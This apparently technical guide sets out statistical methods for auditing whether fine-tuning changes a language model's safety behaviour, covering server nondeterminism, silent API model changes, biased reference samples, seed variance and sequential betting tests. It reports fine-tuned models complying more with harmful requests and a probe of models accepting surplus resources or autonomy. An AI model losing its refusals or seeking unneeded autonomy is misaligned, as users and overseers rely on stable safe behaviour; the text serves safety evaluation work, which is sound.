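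Some safety prompts are among those special cases. If a fine-tuned model starts to explain how to make a nerve agent, that matters regardless of how it responds to other requests. Within-prompt shuffling suits these prompts because it is exact for any fixed list, however the tester chose it. A rejection is evidence that the models differ on at least one prompt on the list, but it doesn't estimate how common such changes are elsewhere. A non-rejection provides no information about prompts outside the list.

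Resampling the prompts of a curated set still shows whether a handful of them drives the result. But the resulting interval describes a hypothetical pool with the same mix of prompts as the curated set. To make a claim about real use, the team needs to draw prompts at random from a real pool, such as a log of user requests. Harmful requests may be rare in such a log, so the team can divide it by topic, sample more heavily from the dangerous topics, and weight the results by how common each topic is in the log.

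## Whether the reference distribution stays fixed

Two-sample tests assume that the base model's distribution of answers stays the same while the tester samples from it, and that the fine-tuned model answers under the same conditions. If the server, the settings or the model behind a service also changes, the test can correctly detect a difference that fine-tuning did not cause.

### Same weights, different answers

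A model's weights do not fully determine its answers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 investigation by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, while computing 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

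Servers process requests in batches, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the software splits its sums into blocks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), calls this varying load the primary reason nearly all such services are nondeterministic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. It adds that the type of graphics processor (GPU) and the software version matter too.

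Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured several of these effects separately. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions and compared the probabilities for the first token of each answer. The total variation distance in the table is the largest difference between the probabilities that two set-ups give to any set of first tokens, averaged over the questions. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit number formats, and BF16 is less precise.

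| What changed | Questions with a new most probable token | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers to FP16 | 0.6% | 0.001 |
| 32-bit numbers to BF16 | 1.8% | 0.010 |
| Serving software, both BF16 | 1.0% | 0.012 |
| Batch size from 1 to 50, both BF16 | 1.0% | 0.011 |
| BF16 weights to 8-bit weights | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| Method of computing attention, both BF16 | 8.0% | 0.072 |

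When Wu and Xu compared five ordinary 16-bit set-ups with the 32-bit one, every change of the most probable token occurred on the same 39 questions, where the leading token was less than 1.3 times as probable as the runner-up. A model can also be almost equally likely to refuse or comply. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) therefore treats batching as a possible safety failure in its own right, since it could change a refusal into compliance on a borderline prompt.

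The temperature determines how much these small changes matter. At temperature 1, a total variation distance of 0.011 means that the probability of starting with "Sorry" can change by at most 1.1 percentage points on an average question, though later tokens can add to the difference. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the probabilities can replace the whole answer, because it can change which token is most likely, and every later token depends on that one.

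Suppose a model is slightly more likely to begin its answer with "Sorry" than "Sure" on one server, and slightly less likely to on another. At temperature 0, the first server may return 20 refusals and the second 20 compliant answers. A within-prompt shuffle then gives its smallest possible p-value, although the model's probabilities barely differ between the servers. Repeating the query on one server may not reveal the problem. When Wu and Xu reran 25 prompts under identical conditions, each of their nine set-ups gave exactly the same results as before.

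Small differences have more chances to grow in long answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size at temperature 0. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points with BF16 numbers and almost none with 32-bit numbers. Commercial services also differ in ways that customers cannot see. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries at temperature 0 to several services and to their own copies of the same two models, and the answers never matched exactly.

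A sensitive test detects such differences because the full null is about the distribution of answers, not the weights. A large enough audit will therefore distinguish two servers that run the same model, though small audits will often miss the difference. A change in the refusal rate from 50% to 51.1%, for example, becomes significant at the 5% level only with about 16,000 independent answers from each server.

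Software bugs can have much larger effects. Karvonen and colleagues describe an error in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks and systematically kept the model from sampling the most probable tokens. The model sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A team that collected the base model's answers during those weeks and the fine-tuned model's answers afterwards would have found a large shift that its training data did not cause.

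The judge also runs on a server. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kasa, Kasa and Negi trained 180 text classifiers and changed the batch shape, numerical precision and hardware. Most of the labels that changed were for inputs near the classifier's decision boundary.

### Temperature, system prompt and reasoning

Changing a model's settings can shift its answers much more than rounding errors do, as the line added to the system prompt did in Dima and colleagues' book reviews. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model complied with more harmful requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while fine-tuned Mistral models showed no clear effect. Cai and colleagues point out that if a service does not disclose its temperature,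 a customer cannot tell whether a lower benchmark score comes from a higher temperature or a different model.

Some models reason in writing before they answer, and users can often limit or turn off this reasoning. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B with questions that offered it more resources or autonomy than its task required. Without fine-tuning, the model turned down the offer in 95.6% of its answers with reasoning on and in 82.8% with reasoning off. If a team collected answers from the base model with reasoning on and from the fine-tuned model with reasoning off, it could therefore find a drop of about 13 points even if training had not changed the model.

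The settings must match, and the result applies only to those settings. Kaplan fine-tuned the same model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two models' likelihood of giving the safe answer differed by 1 point, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice was 30 points less likely to give the safe answer. An audit therefore has to cover every reasoning mode that users can select, with a separate reference sample for each.

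Identical settings can affect two models differently. Kaplan allowed the base and fine-tuned models 8,000 tokens per answer, including the reasoning. The base model almost never reached this limit, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan discarded unfinished answers and asked again, so the fine-tuned sample included only reasoning that had ended in time. A later experiment suggested that the longest reasoning showed more of the harmful shift. If so, discarding it would have hidden part of the change. A tester should count unfinished answers as a separate category and compare their frequency between the models.

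### Models that change without notice

A team that uses its base model through a company's API cannot see whether the company has changed the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a cheap test for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. About 23% of the services that they could reach through the OpenRouter marketplace returned these log probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens.

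The numbers fluctuate from one request to the next because of the server effects described above, so the test compares averages. For each token i, let a(i) be its average log-probability over N requests at one time, and b(i) the average over N requests at another. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all k tokens that appeared:

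S = (1/k) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|.

If three tokens averaged −0.2, −2.0 and −3.1 in the first period and −0.3, −1.7 and −3.3 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2. Shuffling the requests between the two periods gives the p-value.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the test could detect. They made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some variants on ordinary conversations for between 1 and 512 steps, with one example per step. In others, they set a share of the weights to zero, from about one in a thousand to all of them, or added random noise to every weight. They mixed their test prompts with unrelated requests to imitate a busy server.

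They then compared their test with the MMD test of Gao and colleagues and with a set of 100 algebra questions. Each comparison used ten outputs per prompt from each model. They measured success by the probability that a changed model would produce a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | Success over all variants | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
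|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It has an advantage over the other two methods because it uses the probabilities directly, while they estimate them from sampled answers. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning did.

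Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints (individual models offered by particular companies) every hour for more than four months. They could not know when a model had changed, so they set a strict rule. For each hour, they compared the last 24 replies with the 24 before them, and they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule would miss subtle updates.

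The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from 7 of the 10 providers. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because their weights are public. None of the changes occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new software, and in one case apparently only the service's tokenization had changed. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

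The endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year over a combined 42.8 years of observation. If changes happen at a constant rate, about 19% of endpoints would change at least once between a base sample and a fine-tuned sample collected three months apart. This is only a rough guide because rates differed widely between providers. Kaplan cites a case directly concerning safety, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

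Other monitoring methods work without log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes one that needs only the text of the answers, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts that works for any model. In a fine-tuning audit, the team can run such a monitor on the base model before, during and after collecting its answers, and discard the batch if the monitor detects a change.

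### Stored reference samples

Many teams fine-tune often, so they store one sample of the base model's answers and compare every new candidate with it to avoid the expense of collecting a new sample each time. The candidates run on current servers, whose software and hardware may differ from those used to collect the stored sample. Over time, these changes can account for more of the measured difference.

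Reusing a stored sample also makes the errors of the comparisons dependent, even if the sample never goes out of date. Suppose a base model refuses 90% of harmful requests, but its stored sample of 1,000 answers happens to contain 92% refusals. About one stored sample in 57 would be at least that high. Unchanged candidates will then look about 2 points less safe on average. With 1,000 independent answers per candidate, an ordinary test at the 5% level will wrongly flag about 28% of these candidates as changed. Twenty harmless training runs would produce five or six false alarms, and because all of them would show a drop in refusals, they could look like independent confirmation that the training recipe is dangerous.

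In general, if the stored sample has N answers and each candidate has n, the correlation between the errors of two comparisons is

n / (N + n).

When candidates share a reference sample of the same size as their own, the correlation between any two of their test statistics is 0.5. Each test still has a 5% false positive rate, averaged over the reference samples the team might have drawn. With 20 unchanged candidates, the expected number of false alarms is one whether or not they share a reference. The probability of at least one is 64% with separate references and 42% with a shared one, so when false alarms do occur with a shared reference, more of them tend to occur at once. If the shared reference happens to contain too few refusals, the tests can also miss real losses of safety in every candidate.

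A larger stored sample weakens the dependence, and the correlation falls to 0.09 when that sample has ten times as many answers as each candidate sample. But a larger sample still goes out of date, because it only estimates more precisely how the model used to behave.

### Prompts chosen because the model refused them

To test whether refusals survive fine-tuning, safety teams often build their prompt set by asking the base model many harmful questions and keeping those it refused. If they also use those first answers as the reference sample, any second sample will look less safe, even one from the unchanged base model.

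Suppose the base model refuses each of 1,000 prompts 90% of the time. The team asks each prompt once and keeps only the roughly 900 that the model refused, so the refusal rate in the reference sample is 100%. If the team asks the same model those 900 prompts again, it will refuse about 810 of them. A two-proportion test comparing 900 refusals out of 900 with 810 out of 900 gives a p-value of around 10⁻²², although the model has not changed.

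Stricter selection does not help in this example. Even if the team keeps only prompts that the model refused five times in a row, the next answer will still be a refusal 90% of the time. If prompts differ, and r is the probability that the model refuses a particular one, the expected refusal rate in the second sample is

(average of r²) / (average of r),

where both averages run over the original pool. With half the prompts at 90% and half at 50%, this is 0.53/0.70, or about 76%.

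The remedy is to discard the answers used for selection and draw new ones from both models. An unchanged model then refuses equally often in both samples, so a within-prompt shuffle is valid again for the full null. However, the selection still favours the base model if the two models differ. Suppose each model always refuses 90% of the prompts in a pool and always complies with the other 10%, but the two sets of failures are unrelated. On the prompts that the base model refused, it will refuse 100% again and the fine-tuned model will refuse 90%. If the team had selected the prompts by the fine-tuned model's refusals, the result would have been reversed.

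This can happen even between models with the same training recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that such models have different weak points. A team that wants to compare overall safety should therefore choose prompts by their content, without looking at either model's answers. A set chosen by past refusals can only measure how many of those refusals the new model has kept.

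### The base model or a harmless fine-tune as reference

The untouched base model is the right reference for a team deciding whether to replace it with the fine-tuned model. That comparison includes every effect of fine-tuning, whether it came from the content of the examples, their format or the training procedure. To find out whether particular data caused a shift, the team needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the same base model fine-tuned on harmless data with the same settings.

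The choice of reference can change the conclusion. In Kaplan's experiment, Qwen3.5-9B (with reasoning on) refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 78.6% after training on correct medical advice and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. The refusal rate after harmful training was therefore about 25 points below the base model's and 16 points below that of the version trained on correct advice. The remaining 9 points would be the effect of fine-tuning itself, although that difference was within the noise with only 35 requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate by 19 points. An audit that used only the harmless fine-tune as its reference would have missed that loss, because both fine-tuned models had it.

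A harmless fine-tune is a fair control only if its data match the suspect data in everything except harmfulness. Kaplan used correct and harmful answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. For a second experiment, on financial advice, only the risky answers were available, so another model wrote prudent ones of similar length and tone. The two sets may still differ in style, and any effects of those differences would be wrongly attributed to the risky advice.

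Fraser and colleagues used a control that isolates the training procedure even more closely. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in two public datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This raised its harmfulness much less than training on the original answers did, and after one pass through one of the datasets the model was slightly safer than before. The procedure itself therefore did little of the damage, and most came from answers that were new to the model, even though none of them were harmful.

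When a company does the fine-tuning, the base and fine-tuned models may differ in more than their training. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it became less harmful on the same benchmark, while the open models had become more harmful. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers. If so, comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model would measure the combined effect of the customer's data and OpenAI's safeguards.

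### Whether one training run represents the recipe

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed, so a second run with another seed gives a different model. Fraser and colleagues examined how much this matters for safety by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with five seeds each. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gave 150 checkpoints including those from models trained on their own answers. They scored a model's harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

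Fine-tuning raised the open models' scores for every seed and both datasets, but the size of the increase was not reliable. In the most extreme case, Llama models fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly scored between 0.73 and 0.82 at temperature 0.7, depending on the seed. A test of two proportions between the lowest- and highest-scoring of these models would give a p-value of about 0.001. The difference would be real, but a team that had changed its dataset between the two runs would wrongly attribute it to the data.

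Averaged over five seeds, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team that fine-tuned a single model, with one seed, could have found the opposite. When Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark five times on the same model, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models, so the two samples in an audit may have unequal variances.

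Let τ be the standard deviation of the refusal rate between training runs that differ only in their seed. If a team makes m runs with each of two recipes, the standard error of the difference between the recipes is at least

τ × √(2/m),

no matter how many answers it collects. If the variation is roughly normal, the median gap of 5 points between Cao and colleagues' runs means that τ is also about 5 points. With one run per recipe, the standard error is then at least 7 points, so a difference of less than 14 points could easily be due to the seeds. Five runs per recipe lower the standard error to about 3 points.

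Other results suggest that τ depends heavily on the model and the task, so a team has to measure it for its own training recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance. But in Kaplan's experiment, two versions of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice with different seeds differed by less than 1 point on the questions about resources and autonomy.

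The training run is the independent unit when the conclusion is about a recipe. The tester can compute one score per run and shuffle the runs between the recipes. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10 with three runs of each recipe and about 0.03 with four. A team that only wants to know whether one finished model is safe to release does not need this run-level test, because users will interact with only that model.

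### Sampling both models side by side

Most of these problems disappear if the team collects both samples together. It runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same server, with the same software, number format and settings. It sends each prompt to both models, one right after the other, and picks at random which model gets it first. If the server slows down, switches to larger batches or gets a software update halfway through, both models are affected about equally.

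Random order also keeps the p-value valid if the server changes during the audit. The 40 answers to a prompt then no longer come from a single distribution, but if fine-tuning has changed nothing, the coin toss alone decides which answer in each pair belongs to the base model. A permutation test that swaps answers only within pairs reproduces that coin toss, so it stays exact as long as one request does not influence the next. If the team collects all base answers on Monday and all fine-tuned answers on Tuesday, no shuffling can separate the effect of training from the effect of the day.

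Deterministic serving software can help. LMSYS, for example, offers a mode that keeps results the same whatever the batch size, but Karvonen and colleagues note that such software gives identical results only on fixed hardware. A test at temperature 1 needs the same conditions for both models, not identical answers. The team should also avoid testing in a configuration that its users will never encounter, such as 32-bit numbers when the product runs in BF16.

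One judge, with fixed weights, instructions and settings, should score all the answers in a single session, in random order and with no indication of which model wrote each one. If the team has to use stored base answers, it should rescore them together with the new ones. That requires keeping the full text of every answer.

The last safeguard is a same-model test, in which the team runs the whole procedure on two samples from the base model. Kaplan did this for 40 models and settings, with three sets of questions each. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 3 of the 120 comparisons, fewer than the 6 expected by chance. But a same-model test covers only the conditions it is run under. Kaplan drew both samples on the same server, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from server to server.

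The same-model test should therefore copy the design of the real comparison. If the team sends its requests in pairs, it should send paired requests to two copies of the base model, on several days and servers. If the team uses a stored sample, it should compare that sample with new base-model answers collected under current conditions. If they differ, the stored sample is out of date, and the team needs a new one before it can interpret any result for the fine-tuned model.

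When the two models have to run on different servers, same-model tests can also provide the threshold. For each test, the team compares fresh base-model samples from two different servers and records the test statistic. If fine-tuning changed nothing and the base and fine-tuned models run on another pair of servers of the same kind, the statistic from comparing them is as likely as any other to be the largest. After 19 same-model tests, it has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of exceeding them all.

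This threshold allows for ordinary variation between servers, but it reduces the test's power. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar approach to check whether a provider runs a model correctly, and set their threshold from a pool of acceptable hardware. For one Qwen model, mixing two types of GPU widened the range of normal results so much that a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect. The change was much easier to detect when both sides used the same GPU.

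## Testing repeatedly and with a tolerance

Collecting and scoring answers costs money, so a team may want to run a test after every batch and stop once the result is clear. But ordinary KS and MMD p-values are valid only if the team tests once, on a sample whose size it fixed in advance. Suppose the team collects 1,000 answers per model in ten batches, computes a p-value after each batch, and stops at the first one below 0.05. Even if the model hasn't changed, any of the ten tests could produce a false alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate can exceed 5%.

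Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly false positives accumulate if every look at the data uses the 5% level. The figures are for normally distributed data, but Pocock reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data.

| Number of looks | Probability of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
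| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten independent tests would give a false-alarm rate of 40%. The rate here is lower because each look includes all the earlier data. It still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit, as *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also reports. The chance difference between two samples shrinks as the samples grow, but so does the threshold, and the ratio of the difference to the threshold keeps fluctuating until it exceeds any fixed limit.

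Pocock's remedy is a stricter cut-off at every look, such as 0.0158 for five looks or 0.0106 for ten. In Pocock's example of a lymphoma trial, the p-value at the last of five looks was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so the difference was not significant. KS and MMD statistics are not normally distributed, so a team that uses them can instead divide 0.05 by the number of looks, which is always valid and only somewhat stricter. Either way, the team has to choose the maximum number of looks in advance.

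*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) removes that limit for the curves that the KS test compares. It constructs a band around the empirical distribution function that, with 95% probability, contains the true curve at every sample size simultaneously. The band also works for tied scores. With 1,000 scores, it extends 0.086 above and below the curve, compared with 0.043 for a single planned look. Allowing looks at any time therefore roughly doubles the width, and offsetting that takes about four times as many answers.

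### Wealth as evidence

*Testing by betting* is another way to allow unlimited looks, and it works for any kind of data. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each new pair of answers, one from each model, the bettor chooses a payoff function. The pair then determines the payoff S, which multiplies the wealth:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Sₜ, with W₀ = 1.

The payoff cannot be negative, and under the null hypothesis its expected value given the data so far must be at most 1. No betting strategy can then increase wealth on average under the null, so a large wealth is evidence against the null. The test rejects as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

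The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*. Under the null hypothesis,

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. If this happens with probability p, the expected final wealth is at least 20p. But the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected final wealth cannot exceed 1, and p is at most 1/20. The inequality applies to all the checks combined, so a team can check the wealth after each prompt, stop when it likes, or collect more answers after an inconclusive result.

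Power depends on how fast the logarithm of the wealth grows. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so if log wealth grows by 0.03 per prompt on average, the wealth reaches 20 after about 100 prompts.

A simple bet on refusals comes close to this rate. The tester sends each prompt to both models, multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if only the fine-tuned model complies, multiplies it by 0.5 if only the base model complies, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If fine-tuning has changed nothing, a gain and a loss are equally likely on every prompt, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the bet is fair.

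Now suppose the base model refuses 95% of the time and the fine-tuned model 85%. Only the fine-tuned model complies on 14.25% of prompts, and only the base model on 4.25%. The average growth of log wealth per prompt is

0.1425 × ln 1.5 + 0.0425 × ln 0.5 = 0.028,

so the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 106 prompts. The number varies widely between audits. Some would get there within 50 prompts and others would need more than 200. If both models refuse 95% of the time, log wealth falls by 0.014 per prompt on average, and after 100 prompts the wealth is typically about a quarter of what it was.

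This bet loses money if fine-tuning makes the model more cautious. To detect a change in either direction, the bettor can put half of the initial wealth on each direction. The winning half then has to grow to 40 by itself, which takes about 25 more prompts in this example.

The 5% false-alarm guarantee applies to a single comparison. With independent bets on 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%, as with ordinary tests. Raising the threshold from 20 to 400 brings that chance back to 5%. Detection then takes about twice as many prompts, because the logarithm of 400 is twice that of 20. Resetting the wealth to 1 after a losing streak also counts as a new bet.

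### Choosing the bet from earlier answers

The bettor does not know in advance how the two models differ. In *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021), the bettor uses the pairs seen so far to estimate the witness function, the function that best separates the two models' answers, and bets that the next pair will differ in the same direction. The bet is fair because the bettor fixes the function before seeing that pair. A poor estimate reduces the test's power but causes no extra false positives.

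Their sequential MMD test needs no shuffling. The expected number of pairs before it rejects is roughly proportional to 1/MMD², so it tends to stop sooner when the shift is larger. The test also remains valid if both models' distributions change over time, for example because a server update affects both, as long as the two distributions agree at each step under the null. Shuffling freely across the whole sample would not be valid in that case.

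Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, replaced the estimated witness function with a neural network and trained it directly to make log wealth grow. Richter and colleagues applied this test to language models and added a tolerance, ε. The base model and the fine-tuned model answer the same prompt, and a scoring function such as a toxicity classifier gives the answers scores b and b′. The payoff is

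S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where φ is a small neural network trained on all earlier batches. Its output always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so the payoff is positive. For a batch of prompts, the test multiplies their payoffs together.

Take ε = 0 and suppose that the trained φ returns 0.2 for a toxicity score of 0.05 and −0.3 for a score of 0.60. If the base model's answer scores 0.05 and the fine-tuned model's scores 0.60, the payoff is 1.5. If the scores are swapped, the payoff is 0.5. When both models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same mean, so the expected payoff is 1.

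With ε = 0, the method therefore tests the score null. It would miss the swapped refusal rates for the nerve agent and frozen program prompts, because φ receives only the scores. If φ also received the prompt, it could bet on more compliance for one prompt and less for the other. A bettor who already knew about the swap would reach a wealth of 20 after about six pairs. Richter and colleagues did not try this variant.

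### Detecting toxic fine-tuning

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 questions with unsafe answers from BeaverTails, producing ten checkpoints for each model. They compared every checkpoint with its original model on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that models often continue in a toxic way. They ran each comparison 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts per run in batches of 100.

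The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the checkpoints closest to the original model. It needed fewer prompts for more distant checkpoints, often a few hundred. When the researchers added random noise to the toxicity scores, detection took longer but eventually reached the same rates.

To measure the false positive rate, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 runs per model with up to 4,000 prompts each, the rate stayed below 5%. They then compared each toxic Llama checkpoint with itself. Nine of the ten had no false positives, and the other had them in 2 of 24 runs (8%).

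This experiment used deliberate safety removal, which causes a large shift across many answers. A second experiment was closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics, translation, or turning data into text. Mean toxicity rose in all five models. The most toxic model was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 trained specifically to refuse less. With small tolerances, the test detected all five models in all 24 runs.

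### Repeated KS tests as a comparison

Richter and colleagues also ran a KS test after every batch of 25 prompts, using all the scores collected so far. They always compared a model with itself, so every rejection was a false positive.

| Model | Repeated KS test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.3% (2 of 24 runs) | 4.2% (1 of 24) |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 8.3% (2 of 24 runs) | 0% |

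These counts are too small to show much. Two false positives in 24 runs are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 27%, and the totals of four and one in 72 runs could easily differ by chance.

The KS test also did surprisingly well. With 4,000 prompts there were up to 160 looks, so Pocock's figures suggest a false positive rate of around 40%, but the observed rate was 6%. The shared prompts probably explain most of the gap, because they make the standard KS threshold too strict, as in Zhu and colleagues' same-model comparisons. If prompts account for half of the variance in scores, a single KS test rejects only about 0.1% of the time instead of 5%, so repeated looks start from a much lower rate. A team that gave each model different prompts would not have this accidental protection.

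*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows more clearly how repeated testing can cause false alarms. It studies how to detect whether a language model used as a judge has changed. The judge repeatedly re-scores answers from a fixed set that humans have also rated, and the test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The paper compares a betting test with a z-test on the most recent observations, repeated at the 5% level whenever a new one arrives. In 60 simulated streams from each of two datasets, with an unchanged judge, the z-test gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. The betting test gave a false alarm in about 3%, below its permitted rate of 10%. When the judge changed partway through, some of the z-test's apparent detections came before the change.

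### Shared prompts and reused prompts

Giving both models the same prompt makes b and b′ correlated, whereas Richter and colleagues' proof treats them as independent. The correlation does no harm because the expected payoff depends only on the difference between the means of φ(b) and φ(b′), which correlation does not affect. It also reduces the random variation in the payoffs, so wealth grows faster when there is a real shift.

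Dependence between successive pairs is more serious. The expected payoff must be at most 1 *given everything seen so far*, so nothing in the earlier pairs can make the next bet favourable under the null. Drawing fresh prompts and answers for each pair satisfies this condition, but reusing a small set of prompts violates it if the conclusion is meant to cover a wider pool.

In the earlier example, fine-tuning moves the refusal rate from 50% to 70% on half the pool and to 30% on the other half, so the score null is true. If the team keeps cycling through 30 prompts of the first kind and 20 of the second, the fine-tuned model refuses 54% of the time. The bettor gradually learns this and profits, so the test is certain to reject the true null if it runs long enough. With the best possible bet, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,900 pairs, or 38 answers per prompt from each model.

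Reusing prompts is valid when testing the full null, which is that the two models have the same distribution of answers on every prompt. Under that null, knowing the next prompt gives the bettor no advantage, however often it has come up before, as long as the tester samples new answers each time. Reuse is also valid for claims about the fixed set if the tester draws a prompt from it at random for each pair. Li's test relies on such random draws from its human-rated set and uses the judge's average gap over the whole set as the baseline.

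A team can pair each stored base answer with a new answer from the fine-tuned model, but only once per test. If it reuses stored answers within a test, φ can learn chance patterns in that sample and bet on them.

### Why a tolerance is needed

A team that fine-tunes a model wants its answers to change, so testing for any difference at all is pointless because there almost certainly is one. A test that can run indefinitely will eventually detect it. Pandeva and colleagues prove this for their test under mild conditions on the network's training. This property helps a customer who suspects a secret substitution, but in a fine-tuning audit it means that the test will reject if it runs long enough. It is more useful to test whether the change is larger than the team is willing to accept.

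Richter and colleagues therefore test the hypothesis D ≤ ε. The distance D is the largest value of

E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)]

that any network of the chosen type can achieve. Under this hypothesis, 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) has an expected value of at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is never less than 1 + ε, dividing by it brings the expected payoff down to 1 or below, and Ville's inequality applies again. The division lowers the growth of log wealth by ε per prompt. In the refusal example with rates of 95% and 85%, a tolerance of 0.0038 reduces the growth from 0.028 to about 0.024, so reaching 20 takes about 122 prompts instead of 106.

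The value 0.0038 comes from the toxicity experiments. Richter and colleagues left the weights of Llama 3 unchanged but raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 and the maximum answer length from 100 to 250 tokens, and narrowed the range of tokens the model could sample. They estimated the distance between the toxicity score distributions under the two settings as 0.0038 and treated it as acceptable variation. They then tried larger tolerances, up to 0.076, the estimated distance of the model trained to refuse less. The detection rate for each of the five task-tuned models fell towards zero as the tolerance ε approached that model's estimated distance.

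Tying the tolerance to a familiar change makes it easier to interpret, but the result depends heavily on which change is chosen. In a test of translation quality, the researchers set ε to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt, which was 0.0072 for the 8B version of Llama 3 and 0.0604 for the 70B version. With the larger value, the test found no difference between the 70B model without examples and a competing model whose average translation score was about 50% higher. The tolerance allowed for this gap because the examples had raised the 70B model's own score by nearly as much. A safety team could make the same mistake by choosing a reference change that is itself unsafe. For example, raising the temperature can increase compliance with harmful requests, as Fraser and colleagues found for fine-tuned Llama models.

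### What a tolerance of 0.0038 means

The scale of ε is hard to interpret because D depends on the type of network and the limits on its output, and doesn't show how many more toxic answers users will see. D is also hard to estimate. When Richter and colleagues trained the network on more data, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and two of its toxic checkpoints kept rising until they had used the entire prompt collection. For the tests, they used a rough estimate, averaging the results of a network trained on one batch and a network trained on nearly all the batches. A tolerance set this way depends on the batch size and the planned number of prompts as well as on the models.

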